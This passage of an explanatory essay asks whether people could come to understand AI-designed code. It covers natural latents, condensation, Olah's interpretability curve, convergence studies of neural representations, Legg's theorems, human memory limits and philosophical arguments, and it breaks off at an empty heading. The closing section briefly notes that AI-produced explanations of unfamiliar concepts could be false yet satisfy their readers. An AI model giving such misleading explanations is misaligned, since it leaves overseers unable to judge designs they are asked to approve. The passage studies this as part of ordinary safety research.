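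Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that, although natural latents make translation possible in principle, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents over which parts of the world. Two people talking about dogs can do this by pointing at a few dogs. For a person and a system that uses thousands of variables, most of which represent things the person has never considered, this step may take most of the effort of translation.

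### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat approached the same problem by asking how best to organise information for later use. His theory, condensation, appeared in a 2025 paper. The same year, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski explained it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk.

Clerks use notebooks to answer questions from a known list. The manager tags each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. Storing and reading notebooks is free, but each page fetched has a cost. The manager has to decide what to put in each notebook.

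Suppose one question is about rivers and another is about blood flow. Both answers need the same 10 pages on the physics of fluids. The river answer also needs 3 pages of its own, and the blood flow answer needs 4. The table gives the number of pages a clerk would fetch.

| Arrangement | Rivers only | Blood flow only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| One notebook per question | 13 | 14 | 27 |
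| A shared notebook, plus one for each question | 13 | 14 | 17 |

No arrangement requires less reading than the last one, whatever the visitor asks. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. Ordinary compression counts only the total length, so it would favour the single notebook and encode its contents so that the clerk has to decode all of them before answering anything. Condensation puts the physics of fluids in its own notebook because the clerk then has less to read when answering questions. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and their lengths are entropies.

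Eisenstat proved that any two arrangements that come close to perfect for the same questions must approximately correspond to each other, a result he calls the objectivity theorem in *Research directions in condensation* (2026). *Elementary condensation*, an explanation of the theory from April 2026, paraphrases the theorem as saying, roughly, that there is a right answer to what the concepts in a body of data are. Eisenstat is more cautious than this suggests. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain what minds have in common without assuming that one way of describing the world is correct, although his own mathematics identifies a correct set of latent variables where its conditions hold.

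The two theories are closely related. In the example, the shared notebook is a natural latent over the two answers because each answer contains it and it accounts for everything they have in common. Researchers have since proved that an approximate natural latent always yields an approximate condensation with about twice the error. Conversely, a condensation yields a natural latent of the weaker kind, which an agent can recover after losing any one part. Condensation is more general because it allows many overlapping concepts at different levels, which makes it a better fit for a library of helpers.

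The three-bit example is a problem for condensation too. Treat each bit as the answer to a question. Any single question should take one bit to answer, any two should take two, and all three should also take two, because the third answer follows from the others. The notebooks for the first question must then total one bit, as must those for the second, and the notebooks for both questions together must total two. So the first two questions can't share a notebook, and by the same reasoning neither can any other pair. Answering all three questions then takes three bits, which is one more than it should. Demski reports that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible even approximately, because a measure of how three or more quantities interact can be negative, and the three bits are the standard example of this.

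Demski lists other limits. The theory ignores how much computation is needed, so the clerks can follow any instructions in the notebooks, however long that takes. It also assumes that visitors sometimes ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag, which he finds artificial. If every visitor asked a single question, the manager could write a separate notebook for each question and would have no reason to find out what the questions had in common. As with natural latents, the guarantee applies only to agents that start from the same questions. A successor system might organise its knowledge around questions no person has thought to ask.

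Even so, the measure used in condensation is closer to legibility than the description length used in library learning. It counts how much someone has to look up to answer a particular question. Programmers do much the same kind of lookup when they trace a fault. *Condensation and relevance*, a follow-up from January 2026, calls the corresponding property local relevance, meaning that a reader can answer typical questions by looking up a small part of the information. Researchers could measure this for two programs that do the same job without knowing in advance which concepts either one uses.

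### From theorems to tests

The work listed in *Natural abstractions* is mostly mathematical. Demski thinks the best way to check condensation is to work through many more examples and see whether the latent variables it favours are the ones people find meaningful. Eisenstat did this for some cases in his paper. As evidence for convergence in practice, Wentworth and Lorell cite the success of human language, concepts researchers have recognised inside trained networks, and signs that separately trained networks represent the world in similar ways.

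None of these findings tests natural latents specifically, because networks might share concepts for other reasons, such as similar training data. A sharper test would start with two separately trained networks that predict some pair of observations equally well. Researchers could look in one network for variables that are approximately natural over that pair and for others that aren't, then try to compute both kinds from the second network's activations. The theorem implies that the natural ones can be recovered if the second network's variables mediate between the observations. The experiment would show whether recovering them takes a simple calculation or an impractical one, and how many of the variables that networks use are natural.

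## Whether stronger systems move toward human concepts or away from them

The theorems about natural latents apply to agents that already make the same predictions, so they don't show what happens to a system's concepts as its predictions improve. Researchers disagree about whether stronger systems will settle on the concepts people use or drift away from them. Both sides can cite comparisons of trained networks with one another and, in vision, with people and monkeys.

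### Olah's conjecture

Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, conjectured that as systems grew stronger they would move first toward human concepts and then away from them. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described this conjecture that November in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, warning that the account was his own interpretation. Olah replied underneath that he found it fairly accurate.

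The conjecture is that as models get stronger, they become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. As capacity grows further, the concepts become clearer and interpretation gets easier. Around human level, it starts to get harder again because the concepts stay crisp but become "quite alien".

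Olah based the rising part of the curve on finding InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than AlexNet, from 2012. InceptionV1 made less than half as many errors in the annual image-recognition contest. It also had about a twelfth as many weights, so size doesn't explain the difference, but its design might. The falling part was a guess, and neither axis has units.

In the discussion under the post, somebody asked where AlphaGo Zero belonged on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate, but thought the system must have abstractions that Go players lack, and hoped that people could learn them with effort. He expected concepts on the downward slope to be extremely useful to anyone who absorbs them but to take more and more work to understand. If he is right, there is no sharp point at which people stop being able to understand the concepts.

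### A way around human concepts

The curve has a single horizontal axis, and critics object that concepts don't lie along a line. On a line, every route from below human level to above it passes through the human point. But specifying a concept takes many pieces of information, so the space of concepts has many dimensions, and a system could go around the human point as a traveller goes around a town. It might match human predictions with quite different concepts and then outperform people.

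Defenders of convergence answer that the world rules out most of these routes. Trees are a recurring pattern on Earth, and even an attentive alien would notice them. Critics accept this for trees but not for betrayal, which depends on how human minds work. Defenders reply that a system that deals with people will need to predict betrayal too.

People also can't easily list the useful concepts they have missed. Entropy, for example, was useful long before anyone thought of it. Evolution shaped human minds in a world of trees and rivers, so concepts people can't easily form are more likely in subjects our ancestors never had to deal with, such as the design of learning algorithms.

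Even a small share of unfamiliar concepts could make a design hard to read. If a reader knows 95% of a designer's concepts, and one part of the program depends on 20 of them, chosen independently, the chance that the reader knows all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things, as images and text are two kinds of shadow in this hypothesis.

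A network's representation of an input is its activations in one layer. Individual activations mean different things in different networks, so the researchers compared which inputs each network represents as similar. They ran 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia through a vision model and the pictures' captions through a language model, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. If a picture's neighbours are items 1 to 10 and its caption's are items 9 to 18, the lists share two items, so that pair scores 0.2.

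Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, although the language models had seen only text. The highest similarity score was 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. That is about 16 times what chance would give, but far below the maximum score of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that could do more tasks had more similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied.

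They suggest three causes. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks narrows the choice. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

Their mathematical argument describes an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one caption. A common method of training teaches a network to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations that don't. The best such network gives each pair of observations a similarity equal, up to a constant, to

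log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

The similarity between a and b compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance. If each occurs 1% of the time and both occur together 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 0.005/0.0001 = 50, and the similarity is its natural log, about 3.9. Pictures and captions match events one to one, so these probabilities are the same for both, and a vision model and a language model end up with the same similarities.

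Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the proof doesn't cover them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that two kinds of data can produce matching representations only to the extent that they carry the same information.

### What later measurements left standing

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two choices in the original measurements can exaggerate similarity. With a fixed set of inputs, networks with wider layers look more alike by chance on several common measures. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one this way gives 768 chances to get a high score by luck.

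Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeating the whole comparison, and finding a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ

If a pair scores 0.45 and the threshold is 0.40, the corrected score is only 0.05/0.60, or about 0.08.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of overall similarity, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with size. The nearest-neighbour score kept its correlation of about 0.85. They concluded that stronger networks increasingly have the same neighbours but not the same distances, and they think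 this refines the hypothesis and does not refute it.

The surviving result depends on how many items there are to choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the nearest-neighbour test with far larger collections of pictures and captions.

| Size of collection | Score, ten nearest | Score, single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

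Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be the other vehicles. Among millions, a vision model's nearest items are cars in the same pose, while a language model's are captions that name the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion to the collection, at 1% of the items, the score held steady. Two networks of the same kind also kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so the test can detect detailed similarity when it exists. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently.

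Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, on harder benchmarks, models newer and stronger than those in the original study no longer gained similarity to vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that Wikipedia's captions are too short and noisy to show the trend. With detailed captions written by people, similarity to a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a test of general knowledge across 21 language models. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the captions to a tenth of their length.

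These findings are compatible because Herbst and colleagues tested broad categories, using 1,024 items and ten neighbours. They also found no significant correlation with scores on a mathematics test. This matters for AI-designed code because its most important concepts are likely to be mathematical, like rotation in the cosine program, and shared concepts of cars and dogs wouldn't help a reader understand those.

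Similar nearest neighbours are also weak evidence that two networks share concepts. Two networks could group the same animals together while one relies on shape and the other on fur. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If every dog in the data appears on grass, a quantity that tracks "dog" and one that tracks "dog or grass" give the same correlations. A researcher has to intervene, for example by showing the network a dog on a beach, to find out which of the two a quantity tracks.

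### What language models share

Language models are much more similar to one another. Koepke and colleagues gave six models from different families captions of pictures from the same category, and compared how the models ranked pairs of captions by similarity. The rankings had correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, so the models shared fine distinctions as well as broad ones.

Other researchers have looked for particular features inside the networks. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of the language model GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons had a counterpart that responded to the same text in the other copies. But a network can represent a feature as a combination of many neurons, so matching single neurons probably understates what the copies share. The same year, Michael Lan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, a method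 for finding such combinations, and found significant similarities between the features of different language models.

Some of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more alike, as measured by CKA, before training, when their weights were random (0.864), than after it (0.612). In the trained models, similarity was concentrated in the stages that process the input, before the model reaches an answer, and was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. If that holds generally, two systems may represent a problem in the same way but solve it differently, and a reader of code mostly wants to understand the solution.

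All these studies compare machines with other machines. They suggest that learning to read one system would help with reading the next, but two systems could share a concept that no person has.

### Image classifiers and human vision

Researchers can compare vision networks with people directly. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well image classifiers predicted recordings from monkeys' brains and the behaviour of people and monkeys. The match improved as the classifiers became more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but the relationship weakened above about 70% accuracy.

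In 2022 Thomas Fel, Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues compared the pixels that most affected image classifiers' answers with the parts of a picture that people use to recognise the object. Across 84 networks and three sets of human data, the most accurate networks matched people less well. The group's *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) based the finding in its title on three experiments with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain that responds to objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), by Linsley, Serre and a colleague, found that the match with biology had levelled off on some tests and worsened on others as networks reached or passed human accuracy.

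This resembles the downward part of Olah's curve, but other groups have found a plateau or a continued rise. In 2024 Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf trained and tested more than 600 networks. Larger networks kept getting better at predicting behaviour, while their match with brain recordings levelled off. In 2025 Joséphine Raugel and colleagues at Meta varied the size, training time and training pictures of one family of networks. The largest networks, trained longest on pictures of everyday scenes, best matched recordings from human brains.

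The kind of training may explain much of the disagreement. An ImageNet classifier has to pick one of 1,000 labels, more than 100 of them dog breeds, and it can use any texture that helps. Huh and colleagues also found that vision models trained on pictures with captions became less similar to language models after further training on ImageNet labels. They expect convergence only in systems that must do many tasks, so a narrow classifier that moves away from human concepts doesn't contradict their view.

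Fel and colleagues also showed that the drift is avoidable. When they penalized the networks for relying on different parts of the picture than people do, the networks matched people better and became more accurate. Human strategies were therefore compatible with higher accuracy, but ordinary training had not led to them.

### The confound of shared data

Vision models learn from photographs that people took, and language models learn from text that people wrote. If both have a concept of a car, that may be because cars are a natural category, or only because people photograph cars and write about them.

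*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the effect of shared data directly by varying how much training data two networks had in common while keeping the amount of data, the task and the design the same. Similarity rose steadily with the overlap, with a few exceptions in one small type of network. This shows that shared data can produce similarity, but not how much of the similarity between today's large models it explains.

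Huh and colleagues' best illustration has the same weakness. They estimated how similar colours are from how often their names occur together in text, and separately from how often the colours occur together in photographs. Both arrangements looked much like human colour perception. But the text describes colours as people see them, and cameras record the three bands of light that human eyes detect. A bird that also sees ultraviolet would need a different arrangement of colours.

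Critics of the convergence hypotheses also doubt that more varied data would solve the problem. Satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed to measure what they thought important, so adding such data widens the human view of the world without replacing it.

They also argue that physics has no single set of concepts that works at every scale. Treating light as rays explains shadows and lenses, but it predicts infinite brightness at the bright curve that sunlight makes inside a coffee cup. Treating light as waves predicts a finite brightness there, along with fine fringes that the ray treatment misses. Physicists use both, with special methods for the border between them. A system that learned from every scale might end up with a similar patchwork of concepts, most of them for scales that people rarely think about.

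The critics add that even a standard quantity such as entropy depends on a choice, because physicists have to decide how finely to divide the possible states of a gas before they count them.

Some of these objections to convergence have good answers. In classical physics, a finer division adds the same constant to the entropy of every state of a given amount of gas, so two physicists who choose different divisions still agree about every change in entropy. Physicists from many traditions have also agreed on the patchwork, and a newcomer studying light in a coffee cup would need much the same patches. Observers with different instruments see different facts, but whether their predictions succeed still depends on the world. Edge detectors, for example, appear in animal brains and in many image networks, probably because they describe almost any picture efficiently.

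As with natural latents, the answers are strongest for concepts that humans and the AI system both need for the same observations. A system with its own instruments or interests might use every human concept and many others.

### What to expect from a system that learns from its own experiments

An AI system that ran its own experiments would rely less on human records, and its concepts might stay close to people's or move away from them. If the platonic hypothesis is right, its concepts would still converge with people's on whatever both can observe, provided it has to do many different tasks. Huh and colleagues make an exception for special-purpose systems, which may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality. A system that searched only for faster ways to train networks might fall under this exception.

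The nearest-neighbour studies suggest more limited agreement, since today's vision and language models share little beyond broad categories even though they learn from human records of the same world. A system that learned from its own measurements would probably have no more in common with a human reader. The reader might learn that a variable concerns the stability of training, for example, but not which fine distinctions it encodes or why the design depends on them.

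The vision studies suggest that the outcome depends on what people build into the training. Training on human-centred pictures and penalising departures from human strategies both brought networks closer to people, and a system that learned only from its own results would have neither. If shared data is the main cause of similarity, systems should also become less similar to people as each generation learns more from experiments and less from human text. Researchers could check this by measuring how well they can recover known concepts from each generation. The first AI designers would still have learned from human writing, so their code would probably begin with mostly familiar ideas.

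AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, is the closest real case, and it developed both familiar concepts and knowledge that grandmasters lacked. But chess has fixed rules, and people had studied the game for centuries. A system that designs learning algorithms would use the same mathematics and computers as human researchers, who have studied the subject for only a few decades.

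## How much people could come to understand

If the concepts of stronger systems do become less like people's, it still matters whether people could learn them through study. A reader can fail to understand a design because it is too large or because it relies on ideas the reader lacks. Twenty people can divide up a program that is too long for one, but dividing it hardly helps if they all lack the same idea needed to understand it.

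### Too large or too strange

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers, has tens of millions of lines of code. Reading 500 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year, one person would need 30 years to read 30 million lines. But few of the kernel's ideas would be hard for a computer science graduate to understand. Textbooks explain how it allocates processor time and memory, and a programmer can repair the code for one network card without knowing much about the rest.

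In 1955 the mathematician Hillel Furstenberg published a proof, shorter than a page, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He called a set of whole numbers "open" if it is empty or made up of endless evenly spaced sequences, such as …, −5, −1, 3, 7, …, and "closed" if the numbers outside it form an open set. The multiples of any prime form a closed set, and combining finitely many closed sets gives another closed set. So if there were only finitely many primes, the multiples of all of them together would form a closed set, and the remaining numbers would form an open one. But the only remaining numbers are 1 and −1, which don't form an open set because two numbers can't contain an endless sequence.

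Anyone who remembers prime numbers from school can check these steps with some patience, but may still wonder why anyone would define "open" this way. The definitions come from topology, the study of properties such as continuity and closeness. A student who has taken a topology course can read the proof in a minute.

The two obstacles can turn into each other, because the length of an explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has, as it did with the noughts-and-crosses rules.

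### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

People who doubt that a strong AI system could ever be legible often cite a theorem from Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which studies programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. Legg defines the complexity of a sequence as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and says a predictor can learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant that doesn't depend on n. The result holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

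For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by running the predictor, writing down the opposite of its guess, and repeating this forever. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will recur, the result is the very simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The program that generates such a sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so every predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself. A predictor that succeeds on every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

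Legg also showed that predictors close to this minimum exist. His example stores a number h, the count of programs of up to n bits that generate endless sequences. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have produced more digits than it has seen so far. It then finds one whose output matches the digits seen and predicts that program's next digit. When n is a million, the predictor needs about a million and forty bits, plus a constant, and nearly all of them are used to store h.

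A patient reader could understand this procedure, and why it works, in an afternoon, although no general method can calculate h. So a program can be highly complex in Legg's sense and still work for a reason that is easy to understand. The measure also can't distinguish organised knowledge from noise, since a million random bits are as complex as a textbook that compresses to a million bits.

The theorem concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, and Legg traced the difficulty to sequences that take an enormous amount of computation to produce. A single short predictor can learn any sequence whose nth digit, from some point onwards, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, which covers almost anything a real computer could generate. The theorem therefore gives little support to the pessimists' argument that AI systems must become more complex, and so harder to read,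 as they become more capable.

That short predictor is too slow to use in practice. After 100 digits, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. A practical system has to replace most of this searching with knowledge, which takes up space. Legg points out that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time. A powerful predictor must then be long or slow, much as the programs for a chess ending could use more memory to do less calculation. This supports the pessimists' general expectation that capable systems will be large, but it doesn't show how large a useful system has to be.

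Something complex can still be well organised. An encyclopedia is very complex in Legg's sense, and nobody could keep it all in mind, but a reader who wants to know about volcanoes can look up one article and perhaps two others that it mentions. The theorem allows a powerful predictor to have a similar structure. The comparison makes code look a little easier to understand than it is, because the parts of a program act on one another, whereas editing the article on opera doesn't change the one on volcanoes. A successor's code would be as easy to navigate as an encyclopedia only if most questions about it led the reader to a few parts, and the theorem doesn't settle whether they would.

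The second theorem in Legg's paper is about what can be proved. In any consistent formal system able to express such claims, there is a threshold for n beyond which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, even when it does. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. That program would be a short description of a predictor that has no short description, which is a contradiction. Legg estimates the threshold at around 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 characters of plain text. The theorem rules out proofs of this one very broad claim. Readers can still prove narrower claims, as with the sorting routine, and the same paper contains a proof that the short predictor succeeds on sequences that take less computation to generate.

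### How much a person can hold in mind

An encyclopedia is usable because readers can take one article at a time. Psychologists have measured how people do on problems that can't be split up this way. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked 30 academics and graduate students to choose the description that matched a bar chart of invented data. All 30 had experience reading such charts.

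One topic was cakes. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake at 9 and frozen at 5, but fresh carrot cake at 6 and frozen at 5. They prefer fresh cake by 4 points for chocolate and 1 for carrot, so neither variable's effect can be described properly without the other. In a three-way interaction, the difference between those two preferences itself depends on a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing. Each variable had two possible values, so a three-way problem had 8 bars and a four-way problem had 16. To keep the amount of reading similar, the researchers compared one harder problem with two easier ones that together had as many bars.

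Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Halford and colleagues concluded that the limit is about four variables. They had chosen problems that resist being broken into smaller steps, so the result applies more to the parts of a program that can't be broken down than to its length. Someone with a pencil could still calculate a five-way interaction correctly by adding and subtracting the heights of 32 bars in the right order, but might have no sense of what the answer meant, like somebody who works through the cosine program without the idea of rotation.

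In a 2005 University of Queensland news release, Halford warned of a more worrying failure, in which overloaded workers fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves something out, and so make the wrong decision. A reviewer who did this with a program might feel they had understood it.

Memory has a similar limit. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan describes a central store that holds three to five meaningful items in young adults. What counts as an item depends on what a person has learned. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Chen and Cowan found that people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three items, whether these were single words or well-learned pairs, so people who had learned the pairs recalled roughly twice as many words. But *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes experiments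 in which recall tended to fall as lists got longer, even when the number of groups stayed the same.

Chess shows how much grouping can help. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at each position from a real game, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

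Chase and Simon identified the groups by timing each piece. Players placed pieces from the same group in quick succession, and a pause of more than two seconds usually marked the start of a new group. The master's first group averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's groups were of three familiar types, such as a chain of pawns or the usual shelter around a castled king. The researchers had expected players of all levels to recall about the same number of groups, but the master recalled an average of 7.7 and the beginner 5.3. They suggested that the master may have organised the groups into something larger or worked out some pieces from his general knowledge of chess.

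The study had only three players, and later work has modified its conclusions. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined results from many fields and found that experts keep a moderate advantage even on random material, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. Later chess experiments found that masters usually rebuild no more than three groups, some as large as 15 pieces. This count fits Cowan's limit better than the original one did.

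The chess master Hans Berliner failed to win with a queen against a rook when Ken Thompson's endgame table was defending. By the usual estimate, a chess master has learned about 50,000 patterns, but Berliner's came from games between people, and the table didn't defend the way people do. Experienced programmers could have the same trouble reading AI-designed code. Where the structures were familiar, they would take in large pieces at a glance. Elsewhere, they would be able to hold only about four things in mind at a time until they had learned the new structures.

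### Are some ideas beyond people altogether?

People can understand more with practice, but perhaps only up to a point. Philosophers have argued over whether there are ideas people could never understand, however long they studied.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks people could come to understand any superhuman concept. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he starts from the fact that a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can do the same. Whatever a stronger mind does when it understands something is also a computation, so people could in principle do it too, and they can build machines to make up for their slowness and poor memory. On this view, minds that can create explanations differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch adds that claiming the world contains things people could never explain is much like believing in the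 supernatural.

History offers him some support. Most people in 1600 could not read, and nobody knew any nuclear physics, yet there is no reason to think that a baby born then would do worse at a modern university than one born today. Four centuries of discoveries now fit into about twenty years of schooling. But this evidence is limited because people made all those discoveries, so every concept involved was one that some person could think of. AlphaZero's chess concepts avoid this problem, and grandmasters learned some of them, but only partly, and chess is only one game.

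The step from running a program to understanding it is also doubtful. Someone who carried out a stronger mind's thinking by hand, one instruction at a time, would reach its conclusions without necessarily understanding any of them. Deutsch can reply that people don't learn this way, since they guess at explanations and test them until they find one that works. But then his claim depends on human creativity being unlimited, which the theory of computation doesn't establish.

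His claim also covers only things that have an explanation. A forced mate in 549 moves may have no explanation much shorter than the search that found it. If a successor found part of its design by a huge search, that part might work for no reason anyone could state, however clever. To people studying the design, this would look the same as a reason they had missed.

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*. He calls a mind closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, cannot form the concept of an electron. Human minds are also products of evolution, so it would be surprising if they could grasp every property. McGinn's main example is the link between brain and consciousness. People observe consciousness by introspection and the brain through the senses,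 and he argues that neither method will ever reveal what connects the two.

Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys can't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people can ask the questions McGinn says they can't answer. This weakens the comparison between monkeys and people but doesn't refute it, because being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer. A bigger problem with applying McGinn's detailed argument to explicit code is that it depends on the missing link being unobservable, whereas a reader can inspect every line of a program, change it and watch the result. His general point that a limited mind probably has limits to its concepts still applies, but it doesn't establish where those limits are.

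Donald Davidson, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), doubted whether anyone could make sense of a completely foreign set of concepts. Explorers might claim that some creatures have a language no one could ever translate. But they would have no reason to call the creatures' noises a language unless they could interpret some of them as statements about something, and doing so would be the beginning of a translation. Davidson also argued that people have no grasp of what it means for a sentence to be true that is independent of translating it into words they understand.

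If Davidson is right, no reader could know that a program is full of concepts and be unable to make out any of them. But his argument rules out only total failure, so large gaps are still possible. A reader could understand nine tenths of a successor's design but not the tenth that matters. A program's success can also be evidence that it contains a working idea before anyone has translated that idea. Deleting the five speeds ruined the modular-addition network's answers, which would have shown even someone who knew no trigonometry that the speeds mattered. Davidson could answer that a mechanism people can't interpret is not yet a concept, but the engineers responsible for it would still have a mechanism they don't understand.

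Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining a people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could talk and reason, and adults could translate what they said, but they could never understand general relativity. A philosopher among them might use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that it makes no sense to speak of truths they could never express. Some more capable beings might likewise understand truths that ordinary adults never could.

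Nagel's example shows that the idea of permanently inaccessible concepts is coherent, but not that any exist, because he stipulates that his nine-year-olds can't learn more. Deutsch would say that if they can create explanations at all, they would eventually reach relativity, perhaps after thousands of years and with better ways of keeping notes. Nagel's people also don't fit Davidson's description of an untranslatable scheme, since they share a great deal with the adults around them. Readers of the first AI-designed programs will probably share a good deal with the designer too.

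So the philosophical arguments don't rule out either outcome, but engineers who have to decide whether to run a new design have limited time to understand it. Even if Deutsch is right, they can't in practice learn a concept that takes a century to master.

### How long learning would take

A rough calculation shows how this limit could matter. Assume that a reader studies full time for 2,000 hours a year, that learning one concept takes a fixed number of hours, and that a new design replaces the old one at regular intervals. Then

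concepts learned per design = hours between designs ÷ hours per concept

The table gives the result for one reader.

| Hours per concept | New design every two years | Every four months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 333 | 83 |
| 10 | 400 | 67 | 17 |
| 50 | 80 | 13 | 3 |
| 500 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Two hours per concept is slightly more than the grandmasters spent on each of AlphaZero's concepts, and they still predicted its move less than half the time. Ten hours is the average time per idea in a university course that teaches 15 main ideas in 150 hours of classes and study. Five hundred hours is about three months of full-time work, which is closer to the time Adhikari's team spent on one detector design with nobody to teach them.

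Suppose that each design introduces 200 new concepts, none of them hard, and that each concept takes ten hours to learn. A reader then needs 2,000 hours, or one working year, to learn them all. If designs last two years, the reader fully understands each one only for the second half of its life. If a new design arrives every four months, the reader knows about a third of the first design's new concepts when the second appears. After a year, three designs have introduced 600 concepts, the reader has learned 200, and the backlog is growing by about 133 with each design.

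Adding readers helps only if the work divides well. Three people could cover all 200 concepts in four months by taking a third each. But if a part of the program uses five concepts scattered at random among them, the chance that one of the three knows all five is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or about 1%. Otherwise, someone would have to learn the missing concepts from the others, which takes more time. A designer that kept related concepts together would largely remove this problem, because each reader could then take whole parts. If each concept depends on the one before, extra readers can't shorten the time at all, because everyone has to start at the beginning.

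This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, and no one has measured how many new concepts a real AI-designed program contains. Successive designs might also share most of their concepts, so that what a reader learned from one would help with the next. If only 20 of the 200 concepts were new each time, a reader who had once caught up would need 200 hours per design, and could keep up if a new design arrived every four months but not if one arrived every month. Most safety questions would probably not require every concept either, but a reader who does not yet know the design may struggle to tell which ones they can skip.

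People could also lengthen the interval between designs by waiting to run each new one until its readers understood the previous one. In the example with 200 new concepts, that would mean one design a year instead of three, and a developer who waited would fall behind competitors who didn't.

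## Ways to make unfamiliar concepts understandable, and how to check the explanation

The time a reader needs to learn a new concept depends partly on how it is taught. The four grandmasters learned from prototypes that nobody explained to them. Other researchers want to name machine concepts, have AI systems tutor their readers, train systems to write for weaker readers, or build systems from readable parts. Any of these methods can produce a false explanation that satisfies its readers, so each needs a test of whether its explanations are true.

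### New words for machine concepts

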